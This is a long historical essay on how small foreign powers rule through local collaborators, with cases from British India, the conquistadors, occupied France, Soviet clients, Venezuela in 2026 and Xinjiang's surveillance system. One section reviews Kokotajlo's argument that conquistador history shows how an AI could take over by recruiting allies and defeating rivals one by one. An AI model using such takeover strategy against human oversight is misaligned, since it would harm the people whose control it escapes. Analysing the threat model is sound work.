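Some outside powers have ruled for generations with far fewer soldiers than the Americans had in Vietnam or Iraq. According to Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*, about 168,000 Britons lived in India in 1931, of whom 60,000 served in the army and police and 4,000 in the civil government. That year's census counted some 350 million inhabitants. Britain therefore had fewer than 0.2 of its own soldiers and police per 1,000 people, less than a hundredth of the figure in Quinlivan's rule. Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by 2.4 to one, according to Hansard for 26 May 1930, but including them raises the ratio to only about 0.6 per 1,000.

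### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed to control the societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues in *Cooperation and Empire*, his answer to both questions was that local people who worked with the colonial state helped to create, preserve and eventually dissolve the empires.

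Xypolia sets out the theory's two levels in *Divide et Impera*. At the first, Europeans make an arrangement with a local elite, which may want trade, weapons or help against a rival. At the second, that elite has to deal with the interests and institutions of its own society. The second bargain limits what the Europeans can demand in the first, since a chief who collects too much for them may lose his followers.

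*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* offers a simpler explanation, that a disparity of power itself encourages exploitation and motives are secondary. This may explain why strong states expand, but not how 4,000 British civil servants collected taxes from several hundred million people.

Robinson's thesis is partly a truism, as Bührer and colleagues concede, since every large empire has had local helpers. It would be more useful if it predicted who would help. Robinson and Gallagher had predicted in 1962 that urban, commercial and bureaucratic societies would tend to come to terms with the Europeans, while societies that lived by raiding would fight. Ross (1979), in *African Resistance to the Imposition of Colonialism*, calls this an attractive hypothesis that "happens not to be true" of East and Central Africa. The historian Terence Ranger had found no consistent difference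 between the societies that resisted and those that cooperated. Nearly all African states looked for a way to work with the Europeans but also had interests they would fight for.

### British India

The Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that headed the administration, never had more than 1,200 officers for about 250 districts, as Ewing notes in *Administering India*. That is fewer than five per district, and many of them worked in the capitals. A vast staff of Indian clerks and provincial officials did the rest of the work, and Indian taxpayers paid most of the cost.

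The army was also mostly Indian, and in 1857 much of it rebelled. The East India Company, the trading company that governed British India, had about 232,000 Indian and 45,000 British troops. After 1849 it had reduced the number of British regiments, partly to save money and partly to send men to the Crimean War, according to the National Army Museum. Its largest force, the Bengal Army, had long recruited mainly high-caste men from Awadh, a kingdom that the British annexed in 1856. Most of the Bengal Army's Indian troops mutinied, and a large civilian rising followed in north-central India. Historians still disagree about whether the soldiers acted mainly from religious fears, grievances over pay and promotion, or a wish for independence.

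Other Indians helped Britain survive the revolt. The Madras and Bombay armies stayed loyal, as did about 30,000 Bengal soldiers, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The 2nd Gurkhas at Delhi-1857* (2020). By these figures, slightly more than half of Indian troops did not rebel. The British also recruited in the Punjab, which they had conquered less than ten years earlier, and where many Sikhs disliked the Bengal soldiers. Indian princes sent men and equipment. If these groups had joined the rebels, Britain would have had to reconquer most of the country with an army shipped from Europe.

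After 1857 the government fixed the ratio of British to Indian cavalry and infantry at one to two in Bengal and one to three in Madras and Bombay. It also stopped annexing princely states, of which it recognised about 680 in 1910. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, puts their share at 45 percent of India's area and 23 percent of its population, excluding Burma and Sind. Princes kept their thrones, courts and taxes, but Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy and could remove them for misrule. Under Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, fifteen rulers abdicated under pressure or temporarily lost their powers.

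Indirect rule saved the British trouble but cost them income. Iyer finds that the princes raised more tax per head than the British did in the districts they ruled directly. The princes paid the British between nothing and 28 percent of their revenue in tribute and kept the rest.

Indian nationalists began to withdraw cooperation on a large scale in 1920, when Gandhi's Non-Cooperation movement asked Indians to give up British titles, schools, courts and councils. Quartz's *How the British did everything to keep Indians away* recounts that British applications to the Indian Civil Service fell sharply. In 1922 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, had to reassure recruits that the service, the "steel frame" of British rule, would stay. Better pay from 1924 brought the applicants back. The government had also agreed to raise the Indian share of posts from 33 percent to 48 percent over ten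 years. It was making larger concessions to secure cooperation and becoming more dependent on Indians.

Gandhi ended that campaign in 1922, after a crowd killed a group of policemen. Further campaigns followed in the early 1930s. The Congress party later governed most of the provinces for two years, then resigned in protest after Britain took India into the Second World War without consulting it. During another campaign in 1942, the British used mass arrests and troops against a widespread revolt. Throughout these years, most Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks went on working.

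By the end of the Second World War, British ministers doubted that they could keep relying on Indian troops to hold India. Marston, in *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj*, quotes Prime Minister Clement Attlee, who wrote in December 1945 that if the Indian Army did its duty, "armed insurrection in India would not be an insoluble problem". He later told his military chiefs that Britain lacked the force to hold India against a widespread guerrilla movement, and that Indian troops might not stay loyal.

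Marston stresses that the Indian Army never collapsed, and it was still obeying orders when Britain left in 1947. Robinson's claim that rule ended when the bargains failed is therefore too strong for India. Attlee's government expected the most important bargain to fail and left before that bargain was tested. It was also deep in debt from the war and had promised India self-government. Followers of Gene Sharp can take encouragement from the outcome, but less from the timing, because the campaigns of refusal lasted 27 years and never won over most of the people who enforced British rule.

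### The force behind the bargain

Critics say a theory of bargains understates violence. Bührer and colleagues write that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to compel it, and that officials often used coercion to obtain the written statements of consent they sent home. Ruth First, the South African writer, accepts that negotiation and displays of strength often replaced fighting in Africa, and that the invaders found willing allies, but she still traces the invaders' presence and claim to rule to force.

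Historians of India disagree about how visible that force was. Ewing writes in *The Indian Civil Service 1919–1924* that the British controlled India through both the army and the civil services, but seldom used the army for administration. David Washbrook, in an essay quoted by the London Review of Books, describes a nineteenth-century "military offensive against civil society". The army spread its garrisons across the country, soldiers attended the collection of revenue, and officials punished the slightest disorder as if it were the start of a revolt. Ewing is writing about a later period, so both may be right. Two generations of harsh punishment could have made the threat of force believable enough that the British seldom needed to carry it out.

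Once a colonial power was secure, it could offer its allies worse terms. Ross summarises John Lonsdale's study of western Kenya between 1894 and 1908, which traces how this happened:

1. The British were weak and worked in close partnership with African allies.
2. They gained the upper hand and chose which local leaders to support, but asked for little in return.
3. They began to demand labour. Many of their old allies could not bear the strain, and armed clashes became more common.
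4. They gave Africans many more posts under direct British command. Leaders who had once raided their neighbours as allies of the British now "coerced their own people".

When the first local allies chose to cooperate, they could hardly have foreseen how the arrangement would end. But intermediaries could be less useful to an empire as subordinates than as allies. Bührer and colleagues count replacing chiefs with a colonial bureaucracy among the main causes of decolonisation, because the state lost touch with the people it governed.

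Even subordinate chiefs kept some bargaining power. *Accounting for imperialism* (Davie, 2000) describes how British officials in Fiji negotiated over how to apply the colony's accounting rules when chiefs resisted them, and how high chiefs gained a "special immunity". In northern Nigeria, the British defeated the emirates by 1903, removed emirs who had fought them and left the others in office. Xypolia argues that the British adopted indirect rule because they could not afford anything else, and protected it by setting communities against one another and elites against the masses. Such divisions would make it harder for discontented people to know how many others would join them.

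### Cortés, Pizarro and an argument about AI

The small Spanish forces that conquered the Aztec and Inca empires fought alongside many native allies. Native allies made up about 98 percent of the army with which Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, whom the Spaniards later treated better than other peoples. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with only 168 men. But in 1536 a new emperor, Manco, besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards and under 1,000 native allies in Cuzco. During the siege, two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides, and the number of allies grew to more than 4,000, about 95 percent of the force.

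In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests as precedents for a takeover by an AI system. His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that an AI starting with few resources would need almost godlike technology, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had better weapons, but many died in battle and they were nearly destroyed several times. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo concludes that military takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror presents himself as the claimant everyone expects others to support, defeats one rival at a time, and uses each victory to gain allies for the next battle.

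Critics answered that disease explained much of the invaders' success. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Tenochtitlan before the final siege, and an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor whose sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even an empire that lost nine people in ten would still have far more people than the invaders. The second reply is weak because such an empire has probably also lost its chain of command, so its remaining strength could be much less than a tenth of what it was. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped the limit after reading several histories.

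Another critic thought that holding newly conquered land costs more than it yields for about a generation, because the conqueror must garrison it and cannot easily recruit its inhabitants as soldiers. Kokotajlo pointed to Cortés's allies, who joined new expeditions as soon as the Aztecs fell, and argued that empires could not have grown if ruling territory usually lost money. The critic asked why, in that case, no empire has ever covered the world. Kokotajlo answered that distance, language and weaker unity make large empires harder to run. He thereby conceded that the gains from conquest shrink as an empire grows, which is very important to an argument about ruling the whole world.

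A third participant in the exchange explained that the Spaniards could profit so quickly because they left most of the native nobility in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and compulsory labour. Direct control took them far longer. Yucatán had no single empire to take over, so the Spaniards had to make unreliable alliances with a series of small Maya dynasties, and they never won the whole peninsula.

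Kokotajlo's cases are also nearly all successes. Asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Still, the cases show that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. It needs local groups that would rather fight their neighbours than the newcomer, and to profit quickly it also needs a working government to capture.

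### Germany in Western Europe

The best evidence against the view that conquered people can make themselves ungovernable comes from industrial Europe. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe. He concludes that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling its people to collaborate. He argues that a developed economy helps the occupier by providing more means of pressure and giving people more reason to cooperate.

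France is the most important case. After the armistice of 1940, Germany charged the French government 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupying army cost. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White rank the payments among the largest recorded transfers between countries. They estimate that the payments cost France the equivalent of a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years, not counting the workers Germany drafted. According to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, Liberman estimates that, across his cases, a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

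Germany needed few of its own people to enforce this. In mid-1942 it had roughly 3,000 police in the occupied zone, while the French police, who kept order and rounded up Jews for deportation, numbered about 100,000. The German threat was greater than the police figure suggests, because Germany also had fighting divisions in France to guard against a British landing, and they could have crushed a rising.

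In Liberman's judgement, West Europeans seemed willing to collaborate indefinitely. Allied armies, rather than the resistance, ended the occupation. But it lasted only four years, and people's behaviour changed with the course of the war. In 1940 the leaders of Vichy France expected Britain to surrender. By 1943 a German defeat looked likely, and Germany was drafting young Frenchmen to work in its factories, which drove many of them into the resistance. Nobody knows how much Germany could have extracted in a long peace, when it would have had more police to spare but people would have had no German or Allied victory to wait for.

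Germany killed far more people in the occupied Soviet Union than in France but extracted less income from it. The Soviet territories were poorer, lay near the front and had lost factories to evacuation and demolition, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of terror. Still, it suggests that an occupier gains more from a working administration than from a terrified population without one.

Many of the French who cooperated were nationalists. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, point out that Vichy's leaders collaborated even though they could have fought on from the colonies in 1940 or changed sides later. The article argues that political leaders connect national feeling to their other goals, and that competition between French factions kept nationalism from turning into general resistance. Vichy's leaders wanted to replace the republic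 with an authoritarian order, and defeat gave them the chance. They were not simply German agents, since their counter-intelligence service arrested about 2,000 German spies and executed several dozen between 1940 and 1942, according to a Reviews in History review of Simon Kitson's book on the subject.

The simple theory of nationalism does not easily explain this. National feeling gives people a reason to resist only if they think resistance serves the nation. A patriot who believes the war is lost may think cooperation serves the nation better.

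### What fear and interest can buy

All of these conquerors relied on cooperation from a small part of the population, and they gave little in return. The table shows how much of the armed force on the conqueror's side came from the conquered country or region.

| Force | Local share |
|---|---|
| Cortés's army against the Aztecs | about 98% |
| Pizarro's side, late in the siege of Cuzco, 1536 | about 95% |
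| East India Company's troops in India, 1857 | 84% |
| Army in India, 1930 | 71% |
| Police in the German-occupied zone of France, 1942 | about 97% |

The British deliberately kept the share lower after 1857, which suggests that they had learned what a high one could cost.

Few local intermediaries had to believe that the foreigner had a right to rule. Ghulam Husain Khan, an Indian official whose family had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He worked for them even though, as Bührer and colleagues describe, he saw the East India Company draining Bengal's wealth and thought the British would never understand how Indians governed. Others wanted a salary, a throne or revenge on a neighbour, or feared what would happen if they refused.

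Liberman's evidence therefore contradicts the claim that a ruler needs legitimacy, but not the claim that he needs helpers. Liberman argues that an occupier can compel collaboration, which Hume could have accepted. Sharp's followers could correctly object that the French never tried refusing to cooperate on a national scale, but this also weakens their own case, because people under a strong occupier seldom find it safe to try.

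How much a foreign ruler must offer people to cooperate depends on whether they expect its power to last. Germany could offer little in 1940, when it seemed to have won the war. By 1945 the British in India had to offer a lot, because ambitious Indians could see that Congress would soon have more to give them. An overwhelming lead in weapons can let a ruler offer little for as long as people expect the lead to last.

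### The limits of case history

One well-documented case can refute a general rule, as Vichy France refutes the idea that a strong national identity always leads to resistance. Cases also show the order of events, such as which Indian regiments and princes stayed loyal to the British in 1857 and what terms they got afterwards.

Historians cannot tell from these cases how often conquest leads to lasting rule. They write about Cortés because he won, while expeditions that starved left few records. Most surviving documents come from the rulers, who had reasons to exaggerate both their strength and their subjects' consent. It is also hard to separate the causes of an empire's end. War debts, nationalism, a new government in London and doubts about the army all pushed Britain out of India within two years, and historians cannot observe what would have happened without any one of them.

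No empire has governed a large subject population for long without local soldiers, police and clerks, although settlers have displaced or killed the inhabitants of some conquered lands. The cases therefore also cannot show whether rule without local staff was impossible, because foreigners did not know enough and could not be everywhere, or only too expensive, because an Indian soldier or clerk cost much less than a British one. The difference matters a great deal for AI.

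## Client regimes and informal empire

An outside power that lacks the staff to govern a country can leave a local government in office and insist on having its way only on the matters it cares about, such as oil, military bases or alliances. Such a government is a client regime and, unlike the princes of British India, owes its patron no formal obedience. Historians use the term *informal empire* for control over another country's policy without annexation or administration.

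### Informal control in the nineteenth century

The term "informal empire" became standard after *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) argued that historians who studied only the colonies were judging an iceberg by the part above the water. Most historians at the time believed that British governments lost interest in empire around the mid-nineteenth century and regained it after 1880. But between 1841 and 1851 Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, Natal, Sind, the Punjab and Hong Kong, among other places. By 1913, more than half of Britain's £3,975 million of foreign investment was outside the empire, including £999 million in Latin America. Gallagher and Robinson concluded that British policy had been the same throughout: "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

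Britain exercised informal control in several ways. Its navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil to escape Napoleon, and in 1810 Britain extracted a treaty that set a lower tariff there on British goods than on Portuguese ones. In southern Africa, Britain kept the Boer republics dependent on British ports by blocking their access to the Indian Ocean. British governments seldom had to intervene in Argentina, because once railways and steamships had tied its economy to foreign trade, the Argentines who had grown rich from that trade worked in local politics to protect it.

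Military superiority did not always bring this kind of influence. Britain fought China in 1840 and again in 1857 and gained more access for its merchants, but China remained largely self-sufficient and bought little. Foreign pressure also strained Chinese society, as a huge rebellion in the 1850s showed. Britain ended up supporting the government it had defeated because it wanted a stable trading partner.

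In Egypt, informal control turned into occupation. Foreign loans had wrecked the country's finances by the 1870s, and the financial controls that Britain and France set up to protect the lenders provoked a revolt. Britain sent an army in 1882 to restore the authority of the Khedive, Egypt's ruler, and planned to leave once a friendly government was working again. But the expedition had damaged that government so badly that only British force could keep it going. The prime minister, William Gladstone, said, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government." More generally, Gallagher and Robinson wrote that local political structures outside the regions Europeans had settled tended to "wear out and even collapse with use".

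Their critics object mainly to the word "empire". Attard (2022) traces the dispute in *Informal Empire*. D. C. M. Platt disputed that mid-Victorian governments had pursued an imperialism of free trade at all, and Andrew Thompson concluded in 1992 that Britain's informal empire in Argentina was "in essence a myth". Martin Lynn, who studied West Africa, thought the problem was less about evidence than about how much influence counts as imperialism. Anthony Hopkins decided that historians now need the concept, though its usefulness is limited.

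A patron controls a government only if it can get that government to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. The Brazilian treaty passes this test, since no ruler would choose to tax his own country's goods more heavily than a foreigner's. The critics are right at least about Argentina, where most of the trade fails the test because landowners wanted to sell beef and wheat to Britain anyway.

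### What a patron offers and threatens

A patron can offer money, weapons, trade, diplomatic recognition and protection against coups, rebels and neighbours. It can threaten to withdraw any of these, to impose sanctions, to support a rival or to remove the client by force. Military superiority makes the last threat believable. This kind of control is much cheaper than occupation because the threat costs little while the client obeys, and the client's own officials collect the taxes and police the streets.

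The client also has to survive at home, so he faces both of the bargains in Robinson's theory of collaboration, one with the foreigners and one with his own society. A patron may prefer a ruler with few supporters because he will depend more on the patron, but he will also have less power to keep his promises. A client with his own armed following, like Ramzan Kadyrov in Chechnya, can deliver more but is harder to replace.

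Suppose a client ruler cares only about staying in office. He will obey a patron's demand if obeying raises his risk of losing power by less than refusing would, since the patron may remove him if he refuses. If signing an unpopular oil contract would add 5 percentage points to that risk and refusing would add 20, he signs. Under the same threat, he would refuse to hold a free election that he had a 90 percent chance of losing.

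The patron can strengthen its threat by keeping forces nearby, and can make losing office less frightening by offering the client an amnesty or a comfortable exile. But it will hesitate to punish a weak client if his fall would let the patron's enemies take over. This explains Hazelton's finding that American clients could resist reform.

### Governments that outsiders installed

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power replaced another country's government, to see whether the countries became more democratic. Replacing the leader alone did not help. Creating new institutions and sponsoring elections helped only where conditions already favoured democracy, in fairly rich and homogeneous countries with earlier experience of representative government, such as West Germany and Japan.

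Democracy is a poor measure of control, since many patrons would rather have an obedient dictator. Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke use a better measure in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), which examines whether regime change improved relations between patron and client. It seldom did, and some kinds of regime change made later armed conflict between the two states more likely. Downes and O'Rourke argue that a new ruler who serves the patron provokes opposition at home, while one who serves his own public quarrels with the patron.

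Laurent Kabila, for example, took power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan and Ugandan troops, but Rwanda and Uganda could not make him obey once he was in office. Many Congolese regarded him as a foreign puppet, and in July 1998 he ordered the foreign soldiers out. Within weeks, Rwanda and Uganda were backing a new rebellion against him, which grew into one of the deadliest wars since 1945.

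O'Rourke also counted American attempts to change governments during the Cold War, including the failures. In a 2016 Washington Post article, she listed 72 attempts, 66 of them covert. The covert attempts succeeded 26 times, and their success rate depended heavily on the method.

| Covert method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed groups | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 14 | 9 | 64% |
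| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |

Coups and elections work through officers or parties that already have a share of power, while armed groups have to defeat the state from outside. The United States probably also chose to arm rebels where it had no allies in the army or parliament, so the table exaggerates how much the choice of method mattered. O'Rourke found that countries where these operations toppled the government were afterwards less democratic and more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing.

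Outsiders mostly overthrow governments in countries already in trouble, and some of those countries would have had civil wars anyway. Statistical matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The counts also depend on how long the researcher tracks each country. For example, in 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the Shah then ruled as an American ally for 25 years. The 1979 revolution replaced him with a government that has been hostile to the United States ever since.

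Datasets of regime change also have a less obvious bias in the opposite direction. They include only cases in which a patron used force or subversion to replace a government, so they leave out governments that gave way to a threat. Finland kept its elections and its army throughout the Cold War but took care not to cross the Soviet Union in foreign policy. Moscow never had to overthrow a Finnish government, so the datasets omit one of the successes it achieved with relatively little effort.

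### The Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union kept client regimes in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria for about forty years. The Red Army had occupied most of the region by 1945, and local communists took over the police and interior ministries with Soviet help before taking over the rest of the state. Local police then kept order in countries such as East Germany and Poland.

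The Soviet army intervened when this arrangement failed. It crushed a workers' revolt in East Germany in 1953. In 1956, after a new Hungarian government announced that it would leave the Soviet alliance, Soviet troops put down the revolution there, and about 2,500 Hungarians died. In 1968 the Soviet Union and several allied states invaded Czechoslovakia to stop the communist government's reforms. These interventions restored obedience for a long time. János Kádár, whom Moscow installed in Hungary in 1956, stayed in power until 1988 and eventually became fairly popular by letting living standards rise and easing repression.

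Yugoslavia and Albania also had communist governments after the war, but these came to power mainly through their own partisan armies. Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948 and Albania in 1961, and the Soviet Union invaded neither. Shared ideology was evidently not enough to keep a client that had its own soldiers and did not owe its position to the Red Army.

In Poland, the threat of Soviet force achieved what an invasion would have. Solidarity, an independent trade union, had gained about ten million members by 1981. That December, General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and broke up the movement with Polish troops and police. He later said that he had acted to prevent a Soviet invasion. Soviet records show that the leadership had already decided against one. Historians disagree about whether he knew this.

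Control over these countries became a burden. After the war the Soviet Union had taken factories and reparations from East Germany, but by the 1970s it was selling its clients oil well below world prices to keep their economies going. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was unwilling to use force to maintain control. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its system, and announced large troop withdrawals from Eastern Europe.

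The client regimes collapsed soon afterwards. Poland held a partly free election in June 1989, which the communists lost badly. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began to leave through it while others marched at home. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened in November, and they stayed in their barracks. By early 1990 the communist parties had given up their monopoly on power in all six countries.

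Eastern Europe's communist governments collapsed in 1989 after people learned that Moscow would not send troops to defend them. The Soviet army could have defeated the crowds as easily as in 1956, so a loss of military superiority cannot explain the collapse. Local police and party officials had also learned that Moscow would not intervene, and most were unwilling to fire on crowds for a government that might be gone in a month. Bulgaria had been among the most obedient clients without a Soviet garrison, which suggests that the expectation of force mattered more than its presence. Forty years of schooling, censorship and secret police had not won most of these governments enough support to survive without the threat of Soviet intervention.

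### Venezuela after the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. President Donald Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela, but it sent no occupying army. It worked through Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president.

The United States chose Maduro's colleagues, who controlled the army, the police and the ministries, over the opposition. The opposition had published tally sheets from the 2024 election showing that its candidate beat Maduro by about two to one, but Trump said that its leader, María Corina Machado, lacked the support and respect inside the country to lead it. By leaving the Venezuelan state in place, the United States avoided a collapse like Iraq's.

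That choice left the old regime in control of the security forces. In January the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, and the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, had both served Maduro for years. Rodríguez has since put her own people into the government. Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) counts more than 50 appointments of ministers, deputy ministers and other officials in her first six months. These officials owe their jobs to her, so Washington can pressure her but has few ways to give orders to anyone below her.

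Oil was the first thing the United States obtained. Within days of the raid, Trump announced that Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels (worth $1.8 billion to $3 billion at $60 each) and that he would control the proceeds. Gómez (2026), in *Venezuela Explained 2026*, describes what followed as a "US-licensed oil economy". Because of American sanctions, companies need Washington's permission to deal in Venezuelan oil, and Washington can withdraw that permission without using force. The sales themselves are weak evidence of control, since Venezuela's government also wants to sell oil, but giving a foreign president a say over the money is much stronger evidence.

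The government has also freed political prisoners. An amnesty law followed in February, and *Over 1,000 Venezuelans Freed Since Maduro's Capture, Claims Delcy Rodríguez* (Guevara, 2026) reports that Rodríguez said in August that the authorities had released 1,046 people since January. The figure is the government's own. The releases are a real change for those people and their families, but a government that still controls the police and courts can arrest others later.

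The United States has not obtained an election, but this does not show that Rodríguez defied her patron, because for much of the year Washington did not press for an early one. Lozano (2026), in *El chavismo busca truncar la transición tras el terremoto*, reported in July that the ruling movement had tried to use June's earthquakes to halt the transition. Washington blocked this, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio began working towards a vote in late 2027. In September, *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026) reported that the United States still considered the country not ready. Trump and Rodríguez met for 15 minutes that month and discussed elections without setting a date, according to Runrun.es' *La reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez asomó la posibilidad de unas elecciones* (2026).

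A clearer American plan appeared on 26 October. Political Wire's *U.S. Maps Path for Venezuela to Hold New Election* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Washington does not want a vote under the institutions Maduro left behind. Rubio set out the order of events two weeks later, in remarks that Europa Press' *Rubio ve cerca la creación de un consejo electoral para declarar vacante* (2026) reported:

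1. New supreme court judges take office in mid-December.
2. A new, non-political electoral council follows soon afterwards.
3. The presidency becomes formally vacant, which Washington expects in 2027.
4. The council sets a date for an election within six months.

Rubio added that the seven million Venezuelans abroad need somewhere to vote, and that no Venezuelan consulate was open in the United States.

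The timetable is more political than legal. Venezuela's constitution lets a vice-president stand in for an absent president for 90 days, allows the National Assembly to extend that by another 90, and requires an election within 30 days if the presidency becomes permanently vacant early in the term. Rodríguez has now been acting president for eleven months.

The plan also depends on people who could lose power if it works. The National Assembly, whose president is Rodríguez's brother Jorge, chooses the judges. In October it swore in the committee that vets the candidates, made up of 11 deputies and 12 civil-society representatives, whom the Assembly had also approved, according to Ciudad CCS's *AN juramenta a los 23 integrantes del Comité de Postulaciones del TSJ*. A week before the swearing-in, the United States lifted its 2018 sanctions on Jorge Rodríguez, as La Nación's *EE.UU. levanta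 las sanciones contra Jorge Rodríguez, presidente de la Asamblea Nacional* (2026) reported. Washington may have been rewarding his cooperation in advance, or reassuring the family that it could safely leave office.

The first steps were on schedule in early December. The list of candidates for the court came out on 20 November, and they could be challenged until 5 December (Eljuri 2026, *Publican lista de candidatos a altos cargos del TSJ*). The State Department welcomed a fourth round of talks between the government and the opposition on 25 November, but there was still no election date (Mann 2026, *US Wants Credible Vote From Venezuela Talks*).

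Rodríguez presents this as a partnership. In June she called Maduro's capture a "turning point" and said relations with the United States were on the right path (La Verdad, *Rodríguez*, 2026). In October she promised every election the constitution requires, under a renewed electoral authority, but gave no date (La Verdad, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones con una "autoridad electoral renovada"*, 2026). She has also bargained, giving in to the American agenda while keeping her own conditions for the transition, according to Nederr's *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones*.

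The opposition is divided over how far to trust Washington. Its chief negotiator, Dinorah Figuera, thanked Rubio for his support and promised to follow the plan. Machado said in October that she was willing to negotiate with Rodríguez after returning to Venezuela, and Rodríguez called the return a "show", according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). Others blame both governments. In *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado*, Espinoza (2026) reported that the opposition group UDR was demanding a timetable in the face of obstacles from both Trump and Rodríguez. Critics call the arrangement a "gobierno tutelado", or government under guardianship.

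So far the United States has obtained the concessions that Rodríguez could make without losing power. It did this without an occupation and at far less expense than in Iraq, which is a considerable success for informal control. The demand that she give up the presidency is much harder to enforce, because threatening to remove her gives her little reason to obey when obeying also means losing office. An amnesty she trusted, or a fair chance of winning the election, could make her more willing to step down.

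If the vacancy comes and she refuses to go, the United States will have to leave her in place or use force again. A second raid might remove her as quickly as the first removed Maduro, but it could also break up the government that has been carrying out American demands. The United States would then have to choose, as Britain did in Egypt, between governing the country itself and losing control of it.

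## The surveillance and policing system in Xinjiang

The Chinese government has intervened in daily life in Xinjiang, in the country's far north-west, whereas the United States has left daily life in Venezuela to the Venezuelans. Chinese officials have watched who goes to the mosque, which apps people keep on their phones and whether they visit the next village. The government also had far better surveillance technology than earlier colonial powers and occupiers.

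Xinjiang had about 23.6 million inhabitants in 2015. Nearly half were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and many of them call the region East Turkistan. China claims permanent sovereignty, so in Edelstein's terms its rule there is closer to annexation than to occupation. Riots in the capital, Ürümqi, took the government by surprise in July 2009. According to *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz 2018), it had to fly in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police to restore order. Uyghur militants carried out several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014, including a mass stabbing at a railway station in Kunming and the bombing of a market in Ürümqi. President Xi Jinping responded with a campaign against terrorism, which became much harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, who had previously run Tibet, took over as Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary.

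### From data to detention

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police computer system that gathers data on Xinjiang's residents and tells officers whom to investigate. The fullest description of it is Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, which analyses a November 2017 version of the phone app that officers used with the platform. A German security company took the app apart for the researchers. They could read its forms and source code but could not log in, so what they say about the central system is partly inference. In their reconstruction, it works as follows:

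1. *Collection.* Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones record where people go. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The platform also receives data on electricity use and parcels, and officials type in what machines cannot see, such as a person's blood type, religious practice and relatives abroad.
2. *Linking.* The platform attaches all this to the person's national identity number.
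3. *Flagging.* It looks for anything out of the ordinary. Examples are a phone that has dropped off the network, a car that someone other than its owner fills up, high electricity use, a long stay abroad, or a relative who has a new phone number.
4. *Visiting.* The app sends an officer to investigate. If the flag was for electricity, he asks about it, picks an explanation from a menu (new appliances, say, or building work) and records whether the police should look further.
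5. *Action.* When a checkpoint recognises someone on a list, the app tells officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest at once.

Little of this system required advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules. The platform apparently could not determine whether a missing person had left Xinjiang, since the app prompted officers to find out.

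Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14 English* (2019), a leaked police bulletin, covers one week in June 2017, when the IJOP policing platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 percent) to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and placed 706 (3 percent) in criminal detention. A rule in another leaked bulletin, Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20 English* (2019), helps explain why so many were sent to the camps. Officers had to check suspects one by one and put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion into "concentrated training". They had three days to report back.

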